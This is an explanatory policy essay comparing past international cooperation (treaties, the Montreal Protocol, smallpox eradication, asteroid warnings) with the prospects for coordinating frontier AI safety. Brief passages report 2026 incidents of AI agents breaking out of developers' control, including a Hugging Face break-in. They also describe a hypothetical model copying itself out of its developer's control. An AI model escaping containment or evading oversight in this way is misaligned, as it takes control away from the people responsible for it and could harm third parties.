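This shows that prevention can be worth its cost, but other spending may still deserve priority. The measure in the example returns 2.5 for every 1 spent, and a government with a limited budget should prefer a vaccination campaign that returns 10. The minister in the poor country may therefore be right, and rich countries have a reason to pay for that country's laboratories because they would also suffer from an outbreak there. Rich governments have a weaker case for saying that other needs are more urgent. Uncertainty can't excuse the American neglect of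 flood defences either, because floods are common and their costs are well known.

Expected cost can also justify almost any expense, however small the probability, if the imagined loss is large enough. A government therefore needs some evidence that the danger is real and that the proposed measure would reduce it. Pandemics keep happening, so that danger is clearly real. The break-ins of 2026 are evidence that AI agents can act outside their developers' control, but a finance minister can't tell from them how likely a catastrophe is or how much a given rule would reduce the risk.

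## Where countries did act together, and what made it possible

Governments have sometimes overcome these barriers. They eradicated smallpox, ended almost all production of the chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, and built a system that warns of asteroids. But famous successes can't show how often joint action works. The record of international treaties in general is a better place to start.

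### What 224 studies of treaties found

Hoffman, Baral and colleagues (2022), in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects*, reviewed studies that measured what treaties achieved. They searched 11 databases, screened 24,096 records and kept 224 studies, according to Hoffman's account for Democracy Without Borders. Only about 82 gave enough detail to combine statistically, and the team analysed 53 treaties, his co-author Mathieu Poirier says in Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*.

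The studies measured outcomes as different as trade flows and child labour. To compare them, the team converted each result into a Z-statistic, the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how imprecise the estimate is). The effects varied too much to summarise in one overall figure, so the team compared treaties by subject and by design.

Treaties on trade and finance consistently had their intended effects. Treaties on the environment, human rights, humanitarian crises, shipping and security had no measurable effect on average, and a few seem to have done harm. For example, countries that joined the Convention on the Rights of the Child had more child labour afterwards. Poirier and Hoffman suggest in *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work* that repressive governments sign such treaties for diplomatic credit and face few consequences for ignoring them.

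Outside trade and finance, the only treaty design choice associated with better results was enforcement, meaning that a court, committee or other authority can impose a specific penalty, such as a fine or expulsion. Procedures for complaints, oversight and transparency made no detectable difference. The published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, shows that the researchers planned to compare treaties by enforcement and by number of members before they saw the results, so they are less likely to have found the link by trying many comparisons until one worked.

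Treaties negotiated by a few countries also seemed to do better than those negotiated by many. Researchers measured larger effects around the time of signing. According to Hoffman, the effects were much smaller at ratification and had disappeared by the time a treaty took effect. Poirier says this may be because the publicity and contact between officials during negotiations matter more than the legal duty that follows.

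### Doubts about the comparison

Because states choose which treaties to join, researchers can overestimate or underestimate a treaty's effect. If only countries that already plan to cut pollution join, their pollution will fall even if the treaty does nothing. If countries join because a problem is getting worse, the treaty may look harmful. Jana von Stein, a political scientist, argued in 2005 that an earlier study of monetary rules overstated a treaty's effect, because its members would have behaved the same way anyway. Simmons and Hopkins, in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties* (2005), accepted that the bias exists but disputed her estimates, and pointed out that a treaty can attract willing states and still constrain them.

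The finding on enforcement has the same weakness. Governments are more likely to agree to penalties when they already intend to comply, so enforcement may be a sign of a serious treaty as well as a cause of its success.

Z-statistics also tend to be higher when there is more data. A treaty that raises trade by 1 per cent, with a standard error of 0.2, has a Z-statistic of 5. One that cuts deaths by 20 per cent, with a standard error of 15, has a Z-statistic of only 1.3, although most people would consider it the greater achievement. Trade economists have decades of figures for thousands of pairs of countries, while researchers on human rights or security have much less data. The gap between trade and other subjects may therefore be smaller than it looks. The benefit of trade treaties is probably real. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?*, a separate analysis of 2,547 estimates from 71 papers, also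 found a positive average effect, though the individual estimates vary widely.

For catastrophic risks, the largest problem is that success leaves little to measure. Nobody can compare the number of nuclear wars with and without the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The review also can't include treaties that negotiators never finished, such as the plastics treaty, on which talks collapsed in August 2025. Rak Kim and Peter Bridgewater cite that collapse as an example of "institutional paralysis", according to Utrecht University's *Global environmental treaties are paralysed*.

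The review is therefore good evidence that signing a treaty changes little by itself, but weaker evidence about which clauses would help. Trade treaties were the clearest success. They worked with or without formal enforcement, perhaps because a country that tries to free ride by closing its market to others can expect them to close theirs.

### The Montreal Protocol

In 1974 chemists warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases then common in refrigerators and spray cans, could destroy the ozone that shields the Earth from ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported a large seasonal loss of ozone over Antarctica. Two years later, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol. At first it required rich countries only to halve their use of CFCs by 1999. World production and use fell by more than 80 per cent within a decade. After about twenty years every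 UN member had joined, and countries had phased out over 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Earth science magazine Eos.

The incentives to protect the ozone layer were unusually good. The US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the cuts would cost Americans $21 billion and bring them benefits of about $1.4 trillion over the following decades, even if no other country took part. Most of the benefits came from avoided cancer deaths, so the total depends on how one values a life, but it is about 65 times the cost. In the ten-country example, each country that paid got back only a third of what it spent. The United States had no reason to free ride on ozone, so its part in the treaty shows little about how to overcome free riding.

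Other countries needed more persuasion. Members stopped trading in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out meant losing suppliers and customers. Rhodes and Kemp attribute the treaty's success largely to this rule and to its enforcement mechanism. China and India, where few people yet owned a refrigerator, joined only after rich countries agreed in 1990 to pay the extra cost of switching to other chemicals. The fund they set up has since spent more than $4 billion. Poorer countries also got ten more years to comply.

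The evidence was still in dispute when governments signed the Montreal Protocol. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, told the US Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis and that the science wasn't conclusive, according to Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol*. Negotiators responded to the doubt by starting with modest cuts and requiring expert panels to review the science and the available technology at least every four years. If the panels find the limits too weak, two-thirds of the members can tighten them for chemicals the treaty already covers, as long as majorities of both rich and poor countries agree. The new limits then bind all members, including those that voted against them. Members have preferred to settle such changes by consensus, but a government that expects to lose a vote has less to gain by holding out.

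The substitutes for CFCs often mentioned in accounts of the Montreal Protocol were partly a result of the treaty. *Induced innovation and international environmental agreements* finds that the treaty encouraged the development of new technology, although its first targets were low. According to the International Science Council, Charles Sabel and David Victor also stress that the treaty's institutions promoted experiments with new methods and helped members learn which ones worked.

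Progress was slower where users resisted. Jehn (2026) notes that the phase-out of the pesticide methyl bromide was delayed, with American strawberry growers obtaining exemptions for years. He also notes that CFCs were one product among many for their makers, whereas fossil fuel companies would have almost nothing left without fossil fuels.

Scientists detected illegal production of a banned gas by measuring the air, without inspecting factories, though it took about six years. In 2018 they reported that emissions of the gas, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012, although countries declared almost no production. They used air samples to trace emissions to eastern China. The Chinese government then acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again.

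In the United States alone, the Montreal Protocol should prevent about 443 million cases of skin cancer and 2.3 million deaths from it among people born between 1890 and 2100, according to an American government estimate cited by UNEP, the UN's environment programme. Such figures depend on modelling what would have happened without the treaty, but production of ozone-depleting chemicals did collapse, and the ozone layer is recovering.

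### Smallpox

In 1958 Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, proposed eradicating smallpox worldwide. The WHO's members agreed the next year but provided little money until 1966, when they approved a budget of $2.4 million a year with only two votes to spare. Smallpox was still killing about two million people a year in 1967. An American, D. A. Henderson, ran the campaign, and the Soviet Union donated over a billion doses of vaccine. The last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

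The United States and the Soviet Union worked together to eradicate smallpox because neither lost anything to the other by doing so. The campaign cost about $300 million from 1967 on, while the United States alone was spending about $150 million a year to keep the disease out. Barrett classes eradication as a weakest-link good, meaning that it succeeds only if every country eliminates the disease. Rich countries could therefore stop spending money on keeping smallpox out only by helping poor ones eliminate it.

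The smallpox eradication campaign didn't require much trust. Some governments, including Somalia's in 1976, hid outbreaks, but smallpox causes a visible rash and leaves lasting scars, so search teams could find cases that officials hadn't reported. The WHO paid rewards to people who reported a case, and independent commissions checked each region before it was declared free of the disease. Countries kept cooperating against smallpox while the Soviet Union was secretly developing it as a weapon.

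Politics only partly explains why smallpox eradication succeeded, because governments that want to cooperate also need a measure that works. The WHO's campaign to eradicate malaria ran from 1955 to 1969 with many of the same governments and far more money, and it failed. Mosquitoes became resistant to insecticides, and the parasites became resistant to drugs. Smallpox had no animal host, and one dose of a vaccine that survived tropical heat gave long protection.

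### Asteroid 2024 YR4

Countries work together on asteroid threats through two main bodies, without a binding treaty. Observatories in the International Asteroid Warning Network track asteroids and calculate their orbits. Space agencies meet in the Space Mission Planning Advisory Group to plan how to deflect one. Governments endorsed the arrangement through the UN in 2013, the year an asteroid exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured about 1,500 people.

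The two bodies had agreed in advance when they would act. The network issues a warning when an object larger than 10 metres has more than a 1 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, and the space agencies start planning at the same probability for objects above about 50 metres that could arrive within 50 years. On 27 December 2024 a telescope in Chile discovered 2024 YR4, an asteroid probably between 40 and 90 metres across. A month later its chance of impact in December 2032 passed 1 per cent. The network issued its first formal warning of this kind on 29 January 2025, and within days the space agencies discussed the object in Vienna. They decided to wait for better observations. The probability peaked at 3.1 per cent on 18 February and was close to zero by 24 February.

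The estimated chance of impact rose before it fell because new observations narrowed the range of possible positions, which at first still included the Earth. Suppose astronomers know only that the asteroid will pass somewhere along a line 1.3 million kilometres long, and that the Earth, about 13,000 kilometres wide, lies on that line. The chance of impact is 1 per cent. If new observations shorten the line to 420,000 kilometres and the Earth is still on it, the chance rises to 3.1 per cent. Once the line no longer includes the Earth, the chance drops to zero. Astronomers published their data as they collected it, so anyone with the skill could check the result, and the false alarm did little damage to their credibility.

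This was an easy test because nobody had to pay for anything expensive or choose between countries. The possible impact points stretched from the eastern Pacific across South America and Africa to South Asia. A deflection that fell short could have moved the impact from one country to another, and no agreement settles who may take that risk. Rhodes and Kemp also warn that the system could weaken if a major partner withdrew, since national agencies do most of the work.

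### Comparing the cases with frontier AI

| Barrier | Ozone | Smallpox | Asteroids | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incentives | Large gains even from acting alone; trade limits and payments for others | Eradication cheaper than endless vaccination | Monitoring is cheap, and one capable agency could act | Large gains for companies and states that go ahead |
| Mandate | Treaty with a fund and a compliance committee | WHO programme with its own budget | Two advisory groups | No global body can stop a training run |
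| Consensus | Two-thirds can tighten existing limits | Budget passed by vote | No costly decision so far | The United States rejects global governance |
| Trust | Air samples reveal large breaches | Searches and independent commissions | Anyone can check an orbit | Much of the verification technology is untested |
| Information | Disputed at first, reviewed regularly | Visible disease, proven vaccine | Public and precise | Developers hold much of it; danger level unknown |
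| Priority | High after the ozone hole | Budget barely approved | Small but steady | Rising, but disputed |

One reason for optimism is that a handful of American and Chinese companies build the most capable AI models, so an agreement wouldn't need 193 governments to be useful. The supply of chips is even more concentrated. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of the advanced ones, and one Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines needed to print them. Countries that control this supply could copy the Montreal rule and sell only to members of a safety agreement.

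Countries can also start to act while the evidence is disputed. Governments signed the Montreal Protocol while the main CFC producer still rejected the science, and even low targets led companies to look for alternatives. A modest binding rule on keeping AI agents inside their test environments might similarly create a market for better containment. The superpowers cooperated on smallpox even while each had thousands of nuclear weapons aimed at the other.

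However, AI companies' incentives look more like the oil industry's than DuPont's. Frontier AI is one of several businesses for Google, but OpenAI and Anthropic have little else. Governments also expect military and economic advantages from it. No agency has estimated that a country would gain 65 times what it spent if it alone restrained its AI developers, and neither the US nor the Chinese government acts as if it expects such a gain.

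Cooperation on smallpox didn't change the balance of power, but slowing AI development could. The World Internet Conference's *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2025) argues that export controls and technology blockades are reducing countries' opportunities and willingness to cooperate. The conference is based in Beijing, and American officials defend the controls on national security grounds. Whoever is right, the controls differ from the Montreal trade restrictions, which a country could end by joining the treaty. China can't end the American controls by accepting a safety rule, so they give it no reason to accept one. But they do give it a reason to make its own chips, which would weaken the main source of leverage for a future agreement.

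Countries would also need to tighten a weak first agreement on AI much faster than they tightened the Montreal Protocol on ozone. Members of that treaty took three years to turn their first modest cuts into a full phase-out. At the pace METR measured, the length of tasks AI models can complete would grow about 500-fold in that time.

The pessimistic case is currently stronger for limits on AI development. Having few developers and chip makers makes it easier to bring the necessary parties together, but it doesn't give them a reason to agree. They could gain one if unsafe AI began to cost its owners more than it earned them, because restraint would then benefit even a country or company acting alone. The three successes are more encouraging for measures that demand less and give no rival an advantage, such as shared warnings.

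### Treaties that tighten on a warning sign

Rhodes and Kemp suggest exploring "tail risk treaties", under which countries would quickly step up action if early signs of catastrophic change appeared. They mainly have environmental dangers in mind and don't offer a draft. Such a treaty would have to specify which sign triggers action, which body measures it and what each member must then do.

Governments that disagree about a danger could still both have reason to join a treaty that requires action only after a warning sign. In the earlier example, a government refuses a $1 trillion slowdown because it expects to avoid only $0.25 trillion in losses. If the treaty requires the slowdown only after a warning sign that this government thinks has a 1 per cent chance of appearing, its expected cost falls to $0.01 trillion. The expected benefit is still $0.25 trillion if the warning sign would precede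 every disaster, so the government should join. It should join even if the warning sign would come in time for only one disaster in ten.

It is hard to find a sign that comes in time and that everyone interprets the same way. METR's conflicting time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, would have led to an argument rather than a slowdown. Developers could also avoid or manipulate the test that triggers their obligations.

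Powerful members of a treaty may refuse to make the sacrifices they agreed to once its trigger is reached. The EU's budget rules had such a trigger, a government deficit above 3 per cent of national income. When France and Germany exceeded that limit, the other finance ministers voted in November 2003 to suspend the procedure against them. Anthropic's promise to pause, since abandoned, was a similar rule for one company. The asteroid warning of 2025 shows that agreed triggers can start observation and planning on time. No country has tried a trigger that forces rivals to give up something valuable in response to a catastrophic risk, so the central idea of a tail risk treaty remains untested.

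### Starting with a few states

A small group can agree on rules without waiting for the most reluctant government, and admit others later. The Montreal Protocol grew from 25 signatories to universal membership. The main world trade agreement began with 23 countries in 1947, and its successor, the World Trade Organization, has 166 members. In the 1970s seven suppliers of nuclear technology began to coordinate their export controls, and their group now has 48 members. The treaty review also found that smaller forums were more effective, though Poirier concedes that this may be because their members were like-minded from the start.

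These groups grew because outsiders wanted something that members had, such as markets, money or technology. The Kyoto Protocol offered outsiders no comparable reason to accept limits. The United States never joined, Canada withdrew, and emissions in developing countries rose quickly. The method has therefore worked much better where membership is worth having than where it mainly brings obligations.

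For AI, countries could start by recognising each other's safety tests or exchanging incident reports, which would be useful even if only two countries took part. But limits on training adopted by a group without the United States or China would restrain its members and leave their strongest competitors free. An agreement between those two countries alone would cover most leading developers, but nobody has tested whether a small group can restrain frontier AI.

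### A registry of planned responses

In *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Mengesha (2026) proposes a remedy for the confusion that follows when prevention fails. AI companies have policies on what they will do before releasing a dangerous model, but they don't know how other companies, cloud providers or governments would react if something went wrong. In one scenario, a model copies itself out of its developer's control but fails to improve itself further, leaving everyone unsure how serious the situation is.

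Under the proposal, a public authority would keep a Scenario Response Registry. Independent experts would write the scenarios. Developers, cloud companies, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would then file plans in a standard form, stating what would make them act, what they would do and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps, for example two organisations that each expect the other to shut a system down. Most of the plans' contents could stay confidential. Companies with good plans might get easier regulation or access to public computing power, and a company that failed to act as promised could forfeit a bond.

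Mengesha thinks a global version is unrealistic for now and would start within one country, between two allies or among a few laboratories. The minimum is a set of scenarios, some willing participants, a body to review their plans and regular exercises. He also names several ways it could fail:

- The scenarios may be too narrow to include a new kind of accident, or too broad to prepare for.
- Participants may feel safe because they have filed a plan.
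- Organisations may file impressive plans that they can't or won't carry out.
- Companies may influence the choice of scenarios to keep awkward threats out, or officials may do so to extend their own powers.

The registry would help most in emergencies where everyone wants the same outcome. After the Hugging Face break-in, for example, a filed contact and procedure might have saved days in tracing the agents to OpenAI. It would help less where interests conflict. Mengesha attributes the collapse of cooperation in Barrett and Dannenberg's threshold experiments to players' doubts about what others would do. But in those games, uncertainty about where the danger began was enough to make contributing unprofitable, even for a player who knew everyone else's plans. A registry can't remove that uncertainty, although it can remove doubts about others' plans.

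The evidence for the registry comes from similar arrangements in other fields, such as compulsory notification of disease outbreaks and the standard scale for nuclear accidents. Mengesha reports no trial, so the registry is untested. A trial would be cheap compared with a treaty. A government could run the same simulated emergency with organisations that had exchanged plans and others that hadn't, and measure how long each group took to warn the right people and contain the damage.
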